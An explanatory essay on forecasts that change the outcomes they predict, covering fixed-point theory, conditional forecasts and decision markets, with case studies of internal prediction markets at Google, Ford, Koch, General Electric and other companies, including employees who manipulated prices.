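# Internal forecasts that change the decisions and outcomes they predict

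## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A forecast is a statement about how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be. Organizations use forecasts to decide in advance which projects to fund, how many people to hire, and where to send help. The forecast may be a price in a company's internal betting market, a finance ministry's estimate of next year's borrowing, or a risk score that a computer model assigns to a student or a patient. People act on the forecast, and their actions often affect the outcome it was meant to predict. A budget forecaster can't ignore this effect, but a weather forecaster can, because forecasting rain doesn't change whether it rains.

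Social scientists have worried for roughly a century that forecasts can change what they forecast. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's responses to it make its outcome more likely, and self-defeating if they make it less likely. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", as Patomäki recounts in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, and in 1948 he illustrated it with a bank run, in which depositors who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a self-defeating forecast. After a concert, navigation software shows a small road as the fastest way home, and enough drivers take it to cause a jam. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term machine-learning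 researchers use for prediction that changes the thing predicted, "performative prediction". The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", does something instead of describing something.

A self-consistent forecast, which mathematicians call a fixed point, is still correct after people have reacted to it. Some papers, including *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), also call such a forecast "self-fulfilling". It is better to keep the two terms separate, because a forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely and still be exactly right.

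### A project that needs funding

Suppose a company is considering building an online ordering system for its spare parts. A committee asks the in-house forecaster how likely the system is to be running within a year, and it funds the project only if her answer is above 50%. The project has a 70% chance of success with funding and a 5% chance without it, when a couple of enthusiasts would work on it in their spare time.

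If she reports 70%, the committee pays, the chance of success is then 70%, and her forecast is correct. If she reports 5%, the committee declines, the chance of success is 5%, and her forecast is also correct. No other forecast matches the chance of success it produces. For example, a report of 20% leads to no funding and a true chance of 5%, while a report of 55% leads to funding and a true chance of 70%.

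Experience won't correct her forecast. If she starts at 20% for projects of this kind, she will see them go unfunded and mostly fail, and she will revise down to 5%. If she starts at 55%, she will revise up to 70%. Her final forecast depends on whether her first guess was above or below the committee's threshold. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable forecasts like these to echo chambers, because the data a forecast produces never contradict it.

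So a good accuracy record cannot show that the decision was right. Suppose two companies each have a hundred such projects. At the first, the forecaster always reports 5%, the committee funds nothing, and about five projects succeed. At the second, the forecaster always reports 70%, the committee funds everything, and about seventy succeed. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. But neither company's records show that funding raises a project's chance of success by 65 percentage points, which is the number needed to judge the funding decision. If a success is worth $1 million, funding a project adds $650,000 on average, so the first company has been passing up good projects if funding costs $400,000 per project, and the second has been wasting money if it costs $800,000.

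The same trouble can arise when people react to a forecast gradually, without a sharp cutoff like the committee's. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, and whose readers withdraw more money the higher that probability is. In their model, if the published probability is p, the actual probability is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these forecasts would be correct if published, even for the same bank on the same day. But if the newspaper publishes 59%, the actual probability is slightly lower, and if it publishes 61%, slightly higher. A newspaper that kept replacing its forecast with the frequency it observed would therefore move away from 60% and settle at 10% or 90%.

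The forecast's precision also matters. Patomäki reproduces a table by the sociologist Richard Henshel, who separated forecasts of direction or rank from forecasts of an exact number. A self-fulfilling reaction makes a forecast of direction more accurate, but its effect on the accuracy of an exact number is uncertain because the reaction may overshoot. In the ordering system example, a forecaster who reports 55% is right that the project will probably succeed but wrong by 15 points about the probability.

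### The same project running late

Some months later, the company has funded the system and wants to know whether the team will deliver it by the promised date. The manager adds staff only if the forecast chance of on-time delivery is below 50%. On-time delivery is 80% likely with the extra staff and 30% likely without them.

| Forecast of on-time delivery | Does the manager add staff? | Actual chance |
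|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 80% |
| 49% | Yes | 80% |
| 50% | No | 30% |
| 80% | No | 30% |

No forecast can be correct here, because a forecast below 50% brings in extra staff and makes the true chance of on-time delivery 80%, while a forecast of 50% or more leaves the team as it is and makes the true chance 30%. A forecaster who corrects herself after each project will keep switching between 30% and 80%, and will be off by 50 points every time. The most accurate forecast is 50%, which is off by 20 points but leaves the team short-handed. If on-time delivery is worth more to the company than the extra wages, a forecast of 30% is better for the company even though it is off by 50 points, because it brings in the extra staff and makes on-time delivery likely.

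Now soften the manager's rule. Instead of a cutoff, let her add staff with probability 1 − f, where f is the forecast, so that a bleaker forecast makes extra staff more likely by degrees. The chance of on-time delivery is 30% plus the 50 points that staff add, weighted by the chance that she adds them. A correct forecast has to satisfy

f = 0.3 + 0.5(1 − f)

which gives 1.5f = 0.8, or f ≈ 0.53. At a forecast of 53% the manager adds staff about 47% of the time, and the team delivers on time 53% of the time. Every extra point of optimism still lowers the chance of delivery by half a point, so the reaction is as self-defeating as before in its direction, and yet the forecast is exactly right. It is also the only one that is. Oesterheld and colleagues state the general condition: if the outcome always moves by less than the forecast does, by some fixed proportion, there is exactly one self-consistent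 forecast. Trial and error finds it, too. A first report of 30% produces a true chance of 65%, a report of 65% produces 47.5%, then comes 56%, and each round halves the remaining error.

The softer rule makes more sense as a description of the forecaster's uncertainty about this manager's cutoff, since few managers decide at random. If she thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, she would put the chance of extra staff at 1 − f, and her honest forecast is 53%.

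### When a correct public forecast exists

The late project is an example of an old puzzle. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economic activity it was about. The formal reply came in two papers in 1954. In one of them, *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction can come true despite its own effects. Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out their model in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Suppliers of a commodity decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. A published price prediction P shifts that expectation, and the resulting market price is p = R(P), where R stands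 for the whole chain of reactions. A correct public prediction is a price P* for which R(P*) = P*.

Herbert Simon's paper of the same year, *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, examined whether pollsters could allow for a poll's effect on voters and still publish a correct forecast. A published poll may pull voters toward the leader or toward the candidate who is behind.

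Both papers show that a forecast can be correct even after people react to it, provided that the quantity being forecast is bounded and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, but school calculus is enough for a single probability. Let R(f) be the actual chance of the event after people have reacted to the forecast f. Since a chance must lie between zero and one, R(f) − f cannot be negative at f = 0 or positive at f = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some f from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument by noting that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without either lifting the pencil or crossing the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

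The manager's cutoff makes her reaction discontinuous. It drops from 80% to 30% at a forecast of 50%, skipping the diagonal where forecast and outcome match, so no forecast is correct. The funding committee's reaction also jumps, from 5% to 70%, but it has two correct forecasts, so continuity is sufficient for a correct forecast but not necessary. If a reaction is nowhere self-defeating, meaning that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, at least one correct forecast exists even if the reaction jumps.

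Grunberg later argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually". But there may be nobody who can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster can find the correct prediction, P*, only if she knows R, including how far people will believe her, and every degree of belief gives a different P*. Using a richer model of an economy under uncertainty, Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, although the economy is otherwise well behaved.

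*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the assumption of continuous reactions describes social life so poorly that the 1954 results rarely apply. That seems too strong for elections and commodity markets, where the combined reaction of thousands of people with different tipping points is fairly smooth. The objection is much stronger inside organizations, which often use cutoffs. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of school counselors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

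Perdomo also found a partial way around the jump. He proved that a forecaster who may randomize can always achieve calibration, however abruptly people react, as long as the outcome stays within bounds. In the late-project example, she would report just under 50% on four projects in ten and exactly 50% on the other six. The manager adds staff to the four, of which 80% arrive on time, and leaves the six alone, of which 30% do. Overall, half the projects arrive on time, matching the forecasts. But this is a poor sort of success, because the forecaster reports about 50% every time while the true chance is always either 80% or 30%. A reader who separated the forecasts just under 50% from those at exactly 50% would see this at once.

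Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own result with an example in which people's reactions move the probability of the outcome one percentage point from the forecast toward 50%. Randomizing around 50% is calibrated but gives the worst possible expected squared error, about 0.25. Always forecasting 0%, or always 100%, misses the true probability by one percentage point and has an expected squared error of 0.01. The forecaster therefore scores better by pushing events toward certainty, which is a problem for anyone who pays forecasters by a scoring rule.

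### Forecasting each option separately

"The chance of on-time delivery" can mean the chance if nobody does anything, or the chance once the manager has read the forecast and responded. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a decision maker who takes a forecast to be the outcome she should expect if she does not act. A forecaster judged against the actual outcome will not want to report that number, because her response can change the outcome.

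A conditional forecast removes the ambiguity by giving one number for each thing the manager might do. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show the effect with a deliberately crude model of Covid-19. The model resembles the late project example, but with certainties in place of the 80% and 30% chances. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Any forecast is then wrong, because one above one half leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of one half or less leads to no distancing and many cases.

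Suppose the forecaster instead reports two numbers, a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The policy makers choose distancing, few cases follow, and the forecast is correct. It would also have been correct if they had decided against distancing, because neither number depends on what anyone does after reading it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it projects temperatures under several pollution scenarios instead of guessing which one governments will pick. For the ordering system, the forecaster reports 80% with extra staff and 30% without, or 70% with funding and 5% without, and no longer has to work out which single number to publish.

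Forecasting the outcome of each possible decision works only if two conditions hold: the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome. If the engineers read "30% without extra staff" and start looking for other jobs, the first condition fails, because the forecast now affects the delivery date in a way that doesn't depend on the staffing decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues draw a similar distinction in bank lending. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank could account for this by forecasting default at each interest rate, but those forecasts would not help against customers who rearrange their finances to look better to the model. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid forecasters instead kept their horizons so short that policy changes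 would hardly have time to affect the outcome.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check, because the company either adds staff or doesn't, and so can test only one of the two numbers. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish a forecast that is correct for the options people may actually take from one that is also correct for the options they never take. Suppose the forecaster gives the ordering system a 10% chance with funding, which is wrong, and a 5% chance without it, which is right. If the committee declines to fund the system, the 5% proves accurate and nobody discovers the mistake in the 10%, which was the number that mattered.

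### Prediction markets and cancelled trades

A forecast can also come from many people through a prediction market, where they trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Say a contract pays $1 if the ordering system is running within a year, and it trades at 60 cents. An engineer who thinks the chance is 70% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. A colleague who thinks the chance is 50% sells. Trading slows when nobody sees a profit worth the trouble, and observers read the price at that point as a probability. Prediction markets appeal to companies because they give people who know something awkward about a project a reason to reveal it.

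A market price is still a forecast, so the earlier problems return if the committee acts on it. Under the funding rule, prices of 70 cents and 5 cents are both stable, because traders can't profit by betting against either one. Under the staffing rule, no price is stable if traders understand the manager. If the price is below 50 cents, she will add staff and the contract is worth 80 cents, so they buy. If it is 50 cents or above, she won't, and the contract is worth 30 cents, so they sell. The price stays around 50 cents, and her decision depends on which side of that line it is on when she looks.

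A conditional market, or decision market, provides a separate forecast for each possible decision. The organizer opens two markets on the success of the ordering system, one for the case in which the committee funds it and one for the case in which it doesn't. After the committee decides, the organizer cancels every trade in the market for the option it rejected and returns the money. Suppose a trader buys at 60 cents in the "funded" market. If the committee funds the project and it succeeds, she gains 40 cents. If the committee funds it and it fails, she loses 60 cents. If the committee declines, she gets her 60 cents back. She can therefore ignore the chance of funding and consider only how likely the project is to succeed if funded. At a 70% chance of success, she expects to gain 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 cents per contract if the trade stands, so she keeps buying until the price nears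 70. The committee can then compare 70 cents with the 5 cents in the "not funded" market. However, a conditional price may differ from the true effect of the decision when later information influences that decision. This difference is called decision selection bias.

Once money or prestige depends on the price, people also have reasons to interfere. Price manipulation is trading to move the forecast and so influence the decision, such as when the project's sponsor overpays for "success" contracts to lift the price above the committee's 50% line. Outcome manipulation is changing the event to profit from a bet on it, such as when an engineer who has bet against on-time delivery withholds finished code until the deadline has passed.

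## Internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and other companies

In 2005 Bo Cowgill, who later became an economist, and other Google employees opened a prediction market to the company's whole staff. It was one of the side projects on which Google let employees spend a fifth of their time. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compares Google's market with markets at the carmaker Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries. The version published in 2015 refers to Koch only as "Firm X".

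| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Main questions | Quarterly company goals | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Commodity prices, economic data, politics |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 invited employees |
| Number who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
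| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Prizes | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
| Mean squared error compared with experts | 27% lower | 25% lower | 8–9% lower |

Google's goals all had a number or a date attached, such as launching a product by September or reaching a million users by November. The market covered more than 60% of them, and Google showed the prices on the home page of its internal website. Management wanted to learn which goals were in trouble and wanted employees to notice which ones it cared about.

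Google's traders used play money, which the company converted into raffle tickets at the end of each quarter. Tickets were given in proportion to play money, so nobody had a reason to gamble everything on finishing first. The prizes came to only $25 to $100 per active trader, but Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, argues from an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago that prediction markets don't need real money. He has made his living from such markets, so he isn't neutral, but Koch's record supports him. Koch paid its traders nothing, yet all but one of the people it invited took part, and they averaged 220 trades each.

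### Accuracy against the companies' own experts

Ford employs experts to forecast the weekly sales of its models so that it can plan purchasing and production. For six models over 13 weeks, Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before the experts issued theirs. Almost none of the traders could see the experts' forecasts, so they weren't simply copying them. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', which means its typical miss was about 14% smaller.

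With only 78 forecasts to compare, the result had a p-value of 0.104. If the market and the experts were equally good, luck would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The experts also knew things that the traders didn't. The mix of the two forecasts that best matched actual sales had a weight of 0.67 on the market and 0.38 on the experts, which suggests that Ford should have used both.

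The statistical evidence is much stronger at Google, where the p-value was 0.00004, but the markets were compared with weaker forecasts. Google had no official forecasts of most of these quantities. Before opening a market on new Gmail users, for example, the organizers asked the Gmail product manager to divide the possible numbers into five equally likely ranges, and the study treated the boundaries between the ranges as the manager's forecast. Product managers may well have put less care into this than Ford's forecasters put into predicting car sales. Koch's market beat a similar benchmark by less than a tenth.

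### Optimism and insiders

Google's traders were too optimistic, mostly about finishing projects on schedule. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated that a contract on timely completion that cost 50 cents was worth only about 25 cents on average. They found no clear bias in the markets on user numbers or product quality, and traders were slightly too pessimistic about outside news.

Part of the optimism in Google's markets was probably due to mood. After a 2% rise in Google's stock, contracts on good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more, and the effect soon faded. To impress their bosses, employees may also have bet that they would meet their own deadlines, but they had no obvious reason to do this more when the stock rose. Inexperience also contributed. Recent hires, most of them straight from university, were more optimistic than other traders. Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet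 only 65% of the time, and newcomers may have mistaken those goals for forecasts. By the end of the period the optimism had disappeared, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out.

The study also matched trades to traders' jobs. A project's members and their friends made about 10% of the trades in markets on that project. They leaned optimistic, although the statistical evidence is clear only for the friends. They neither gained nor lost reliably. Programmers did better, largely by selling overpriced contracts.

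Google's experience gives companies reason to doubt that a market will get project teams to reveal bad news. The correction there came from well-informed colleagues who had no stake in the project. *The flow of information at the Googleplex* (Cowgill 2008) reports that traders in the same location tended to make the same trades at the same time, so those colleagues held fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

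### The hiring goal that Google missed for six quarters

One of Google's quarterly goals was to hire a senior executive to lead an important new objective. Google missed the goal six quarters in a row, and employees had bet heavily against it. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked about the betting: "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." The executive then said that management had looked into the problem, adjusted its plans for the new team, and made some hard decisions about what kind of candidate it wanted. The executive said management expected to fill the post in the coming quarter, and it did.

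If the low price prompted the new plan, it was a self-defeating forecast, like a forecast of delay that leads managers to add staff to a project. A company should want its prediction market to prompt such changes, but this one could have worsened the market's accuracy score. Suppose the price had been 10 cents in all seven quarters. Each of the six misses would add a squared error of 0.01, and the successful hire would add 0.81, for an average error of about 0.12. That is about twelve times the average of 0.01 that the market would have had if management had ignored it and failed a seventh time.

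The size of the penalty depends on when the analyst records the price. If traders hear about the new plan and buy until the price reaches 70 cents, the squared error at that price is only 0.09. To judge its market fairly, a company should therefore keep a record of the price management saw, the date management acted, and the price afterward.

Rescues like this may have distorted the accuracy figures for Google's market as a whole. If executives had regularly saved goals that traders expected to fail, contracts on those goals would have paid out more often than their prices implied. Google's contracts priced below 20 cents did pay out slightly more often than that, but rescues may not explain it. Koch's market showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and it included outcomes its managers couldn't change, such as the unemployment rate. Google's prices on project completion were also too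 high overall, whereas frequent rescues would tend to make them too low. Either rescues were rare, or the traders were even more overoptimistic than the figures show.

It is also far from certain that the market caused the hire. Cowgill and Zitzewitz write that the trading embarrassed the executive into trying harder. The executive mentioned the betting but didn't credit it with the change of plan, and six failures in a row would have been a reason to reconsider anyway. The search might also have succeeded on the seventh attempt without a new plan. The story does show that the price reached people who could act on it, which most companies can't show about their own markets.

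The two economists had hoped to find out by choosing at random which goals would get a market, then comparing how often Google met the goals in each group. They gave up when they calculated that Google had too few suitable goals for the experiment to detect any plausible effect. For example, if each group had 50 goals and Google normally met 65% of its goals, markets would have to raise that rate to nearly 90% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

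### A vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier at Ford

Ford also ran a market on features for future cars, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Each contract paid out if a focus group showed enough interest in a feature at a stated price. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, whatever price its contract traded at, so unlike the organizer of an ordinary conditional market, it never had to cancel any trades.

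Ford supplemented the focus group's actual response with the market's prediction of it. Focus groups are expensive and small, so one unusual group can mislead a company. Employees are cheap to ask, but they may like a feature because a colleague designed it. Paying them to predict the focus group's reaction gave them a reason to set their own tastes aside. In a 2011 press release, Ford said it had decided against a Ford-branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum based on trading in this market.

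This design avoids much of the trouble with feedback because a focus group settled the bets. Ford's decision about what to build couldn't change the payout, so traders didn't need to guess what Ford would do. But the market predicted the focus group's reaction instead of sales. Since Ford left out the vacuum and the bike carrier, it never learned how well they would have sold.

The features market was also the least accurate of those that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. It covered 48 features over about two weeks and overpriced most of those trading below 70 cents. Features with only lukewarm support among employees never reached the required level of interest. Overpricing makes it safer to reject a feature with a low price than to approve one with a middling price, so it gives no reason to think Ford was wrong about the vacuum.

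Ford then changed the rules so that contracts in its later feature markets paid out according to the market's own final price. Economists call this a beauty contest, because each trader has to guess what the other traders will think. If everybody expects a final price of 80 cents, that forecast is correct, and the same is true of 20 cents. Every price is therefore a self-consistent forecast, with no focus group result to correct it.

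### Deadlines and sales at other companies

Companies tried internal markets before Google did. Gerhard Ortner described an experiment at Siemens in 1998 in which traders were certain that the company would deliver a software project late, while its planning tools still showed that it could meet the deadline. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland call the case a success for the market but don't mention any manager changing the plan in response.

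Collins writes in *Prediction markets* that Microsoft's markets on software schedules helped project managers spot possible delays earlier, but he doesn't say whether the managers then made up any time. Yagudin and colleagues, drawing on an internal Microsoft document, write that employees were also good at predicting outside reviews of the company's products, perhaps because each of them knew a different part of the product.

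Hewlett-Packard and Intel used markets to forecast sales. According to Collins, a handful of traders beat the official forecast 75% of the time in the Hewlett-Packard experiment, which Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott reported in 2002. The company already had an expert who produced the official forecast. It ran the market with academics at the California Institute of Technology and seems to have stopped using it when the collaboration ended, so its planners probably never depended on the market.

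Intel's experiment, which Gillen, Plott and Shum described in 2013, covered 46 combinations of product and period, compared with Ford's 78. Intel probably did use such forecasts, since Collins, citing a 2007 Intel report, writes that the company's markets on demand for new products allowed it to manage inventory better. But Collins mentions this in only one sentence of a textbook, and doesn't say how much money Intel saved or whether planners ever overruled the market.

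Of these companies, Koch had the closest link between forecasts and decisions. A senior manager in its strategic planning department started the market and picked the traders for their expertise. He wanted forecasts, but he also thought his colleagues were overconfident and that regular betting would teach them to think in probabilities. If it did, the market could have improved Koch's decisions even when nobody looked at its prices.

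### Employees who bet on their own projects

Koch's traders had little influence over the unemployment rate, but an engineer who bets on her own project's deadline can affect the outcome by working late or going home early. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models this situation mathematically. In the model, employees disagree about whether a project will finish on time and trade a contract that pays $1 if it does. Each employee also chooses how much effort to put into helping or harming the project. Helping is as hard as harming, and each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. All the traders know that everyone can affect the outcome.

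Effort in the model changes the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, π/(1 − π), and an effort of m adds m to their logarithm. Helping makes m positive and harming makes it negative. Employees who will profit from success choose to help, and those who will profit from failure choose to harm. Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition for how far each employee goes simplifies to

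c′(m) = (π − p)/A

Here c′(m) is the cost of a little more effort, π is the employee's own estimate of the chance of success, p is the price, and A measures how much she dislikes risk. An employee bets more, and so interferes more, when her estimate is further from the price or when she is less cautious.

An engineer and an accountant may be equally cautious but disagree about whether a project will finish on time. After allowing for each other's interference, the engineer puts the chance at 60% and the accountant puts it at 20%. In the model, the log odds of the price are the average of theirs, which makes the price 38 cents. The engineer is 22 points above the price and the accountant is 18 points below it. If the burden of effort rises with its square, the engineer does 22 units of work to help the project for every 18 the accountant does to harm it, so 40 units of work leave the project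 4 units better off.

Interference does more harm than good to a project that looks likely to succeed. If the engineer thinks 80% and the accountant 40%, the price is 62 cents. The accountant is now further from the price than the engineer is, so the accountant's harm outweighs the engineer's help. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that whenever two equally cautious traders disagree, their interference on balance helps a project priced below 50 cents and hurts one priced above 50 cents. This happens because a given push to the log odds changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0 or 100%, so the trader whose estimate is closer to 50% gains more from the same effort. In a project priced below 50 cents, that trader is the optimist. The net interference never moves the price across 50 cents.

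The model does not include managers who act on the price or traders who manipulate it, for example to win funding for their own proposals. It also assumes that traders ignore their own influence on the price, which is implausible in a market with two people. Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure how much interference occurs in real companies.

Google's records give little reason to worry about sabotage. A prize of $25 to $100 is a weak incentive to sabotage a project, especially for someone who might lose her job over it. If anything, team members and their friends tended to bet on success, which in the model makes people work harder. But the accuracy figures can't rule out interference. In the model, the price already reflects how much everyone will help or harm the project, so a market can be perfectly calibrated on projects that its own traders are damaging. To detect the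 damage, a company would have to compare similar projects with and without a market, and Google was too small to run that experiment.

### Why most companies gave up their markets

Yagudin and colleagues name more than two dozen organizations that have used prediction markets, including Boeing, General Electric, Goldman Sachs and Procter & Gamble. Most of these markets were short-lived. The three forecasters wrote their review in 2021 for Upstart, a lending company that was considering setting up its own market, and advised against it. They said they were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than in any explanation of why.

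Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, blames office politics. He argues that managers often have aims they can't admit to, and that an accurate public forecast exposes those aims. For example, a manager who volunteers to lead a hiring committee may want a decent candidate who will be an ally, and a market on which candidate would be best for the company would get in the way. The best evidence for this view comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who know of four companies where senior management had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. They couldn't name one of those projects, but they think most readers would have heard of the debacle it became.

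Even these four cases can be interpreted in more than one way. Executives may dislike an early, public measure of a project that is going badly, or they may already know about the problems, in which case the market's main effect is to discourage staff. A forecast that an important project will fail can also be inside information, which the company would have to disclose to shareholders or stop employees from trading on.

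In an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, called this last point the main problem with the company's first market. Google most wanted probabilities for its most sensitive questions, such as whether an acquisition would go through, but anyone who saw the price of such a contract would become an insider. Google kept its advertising revenue out of the market for the same reason. The law therefore explains why Google's market avoided the most valuable questions, but not why a company would stop forecasting ordinary software deadlines.

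A more mundane explanation is that the markets cost more than they were worth. Google's raffles cost about $100,000 over ten quarters, but Yagudin and colleagues guess that the employees' time was worth roughly $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. The markets also need questions that are precise enough to settle and relevant to a real decision, and few people are good at writing them. Even an accurate forecast is useless if it changes no decision. A manager may already know that her project is late, and she may have no one to add to it whatever the forecast. Losing bettors may also resent the winners, and colleagues who have bet against a project may start hoping that it fails.

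The three reviewers disagreed about how much to conclude from the failures. Nuño Sempere pointed out that companies readily buy software that forecasts sales or staff turnover, so they can't be averse to forecasts in general. He concluded that prediction markets were probably too much work for too little benefit. Misha Yagudin replied that many good management techniques remain little known, so a method's unpopularity is weak evidence against it.

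Office politics seems the best explanation for the four forced closures, but it explains the other cases poorly. Hewlett-Packard's market predicted printer sales, which threatened few people's reputations, yet it lapsed when the academics left. Google's first market wound down after its founders left and nobody knew what to do with it. If managers had been relying on those prices, someone would probably have taken over the work. Koch's market kept nearly all its traders for almost five years. That fits the political explanation, since nobody at Koch was responsible for the price of oil, but the traders may also have stayed because they were planners forecasting things they needed to know for their jobs.

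### Google's second market and company use in 2026

Google employees launched a new internal market in 2020. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reported more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees and found the market "fairly accurate" on its first 200 probability questions. In this version, anyone could propose a question, moderators tidied up the wording, and successful forecasters had more influence over the consensus.

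The second market had many more participants than the first, but there is no sign that it had more influence. The Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no evidence that executives gave it much attention. Employees most often used it to estimate when they would have to return to the office. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), Dan Schwarz, who helped to build the market, describes how hard it was to turn its predictions into something decision-makers could use.

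Schwarz has since become more doubtful about prediction markets in general. In a 2026 interview with Collier in *Behind the scenes*, he said their value was falling quickly because people could get a good forecast by asking an AI system directly. He now runs an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in that being true.

Companies' dealings with prediction markets in 2026 have mostly involved the large public exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. *Using prediction market signals to improve forecasting* (Chandarana, Ahmed and Digwal, 2026), published by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, describes banks and financial technology firms that feed public prices into their own forecasts and risk assessments. Those prices can help a bank forecast interest rates or elections, but not whether its new software will be ready on time. Meta employees have been testing a prediction app that uses no real money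 (TechSpot, *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app*, 2026), but this looks like a trial of a product for the public rather than a way to advise Meta's managers.

Employers also worry about what their staff do on these exchanges. Employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG allegedly used inside information to make money there (Parisi, 2026, *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*). At least half of the US banks that regulators consider systemically important now limit their employees' personal trades (Haque, 2026, *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*). "Mention markets", which pay out if somebody says a particular word in public, remain a concern because an employee who helps write the chief executive's speech can bet on a word and then put it in.

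## General Electric's idea market and experiments on manipulating prices

In 2006 General Electric ran an idea market and paid employees according to the market's own prices, so they had no outside event to bet on or change. The company also gave $50,000 of research funding to the highest-priced idea, so anyone who had proposed an idea had a reason to push its price up.

General Electric ran ten idea markets, which it called Imagination Markets. The fourth was in part of its energy business. The five employees responsible for it describe it in The Journal of Prediction Markets' *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009). GE invited 1,236 salaried staff, of whom 186 registered and 110 traded. The organizers opened the market with eight ideas for technologies and products. Employees proposed 54 more in the first two weeks, and a review team admitted 32 of them, for a total of 40.

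Each participant started with $3,000 in play money and 15 shares of every idea, and received another $1,000 a week. Shares could trade from $1 to $99. GE asked traders to consider how much customers would value an idea, what return it would bring, and whether it deserved funding the following year. When the market closed after three weeks, each share paid its average price over the last five trading days, weighted by the number of shares traded. The prizes for the three traders with the most valuable portfolios were an iPod, a $100 gift card and a $50 gift card. GE gave the same prizes for the top three ideas.

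Traders in GE's market earned nothing for being right about an idea's value, because the payout depended on the share price at the end of trading. Suppose a trader thought that an idea trading at $95 was really worth $40. In an ordinary prediction market, she could bet against it and collect when it failed. At GE, if the idea's supporters kept paying $95 until the end, each share paid about $95, and she would have done better to buy at $90 than to sell. Marco Ottaviani, whose model of outcome manipulation came up in connection with Google, called GE's market a textbook beauty contest in a commentary for the same issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets. Ford's later feature markets were also beauty contests.

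### Founders who bought their own ideas

GE's organizers call the people who submitted ideas "founders". They made up 29% of traders and took part in 39% of all trades, including trades in other people's ideas. In six of the top ten ideas, the founder accounted for more than 30% of the shares traded. In the idea that finished fifth, the founder accounted for 72%.

Some founders propped up the price of their own idea with large standing orders. If the idea was trading at about $95, its founder would offer to buy 100 shares at $94 and sell 100 at $96. The price then stayed between $94 and $96 until other traders used up one of the orders, and the founder would place it again. Several founders sold all their other holdings to raise cash for their own idea.

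This cost the founders play money. Their portfolios finished at an average of $30,529, compared with $32,556 for other traders, and the four lowest-ranked traders were all founders. The last-place trader, who had founded the idea that finished fifth, bought shares at an average of 11% above their closing value and sold at an average of 5% below it. To the organizers, the selling looked partly like an attempt to drive down the prices of rival ideas.

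This was still a sensible way to trade, because only the top three traders won prizes for their play money. A founder who fell from 50th place to 186th lost no prize, and she might gain $50,000 for her project. GE also raffled two gift cards with one ticket per trade, so frequent trading improved her chances of winning one.

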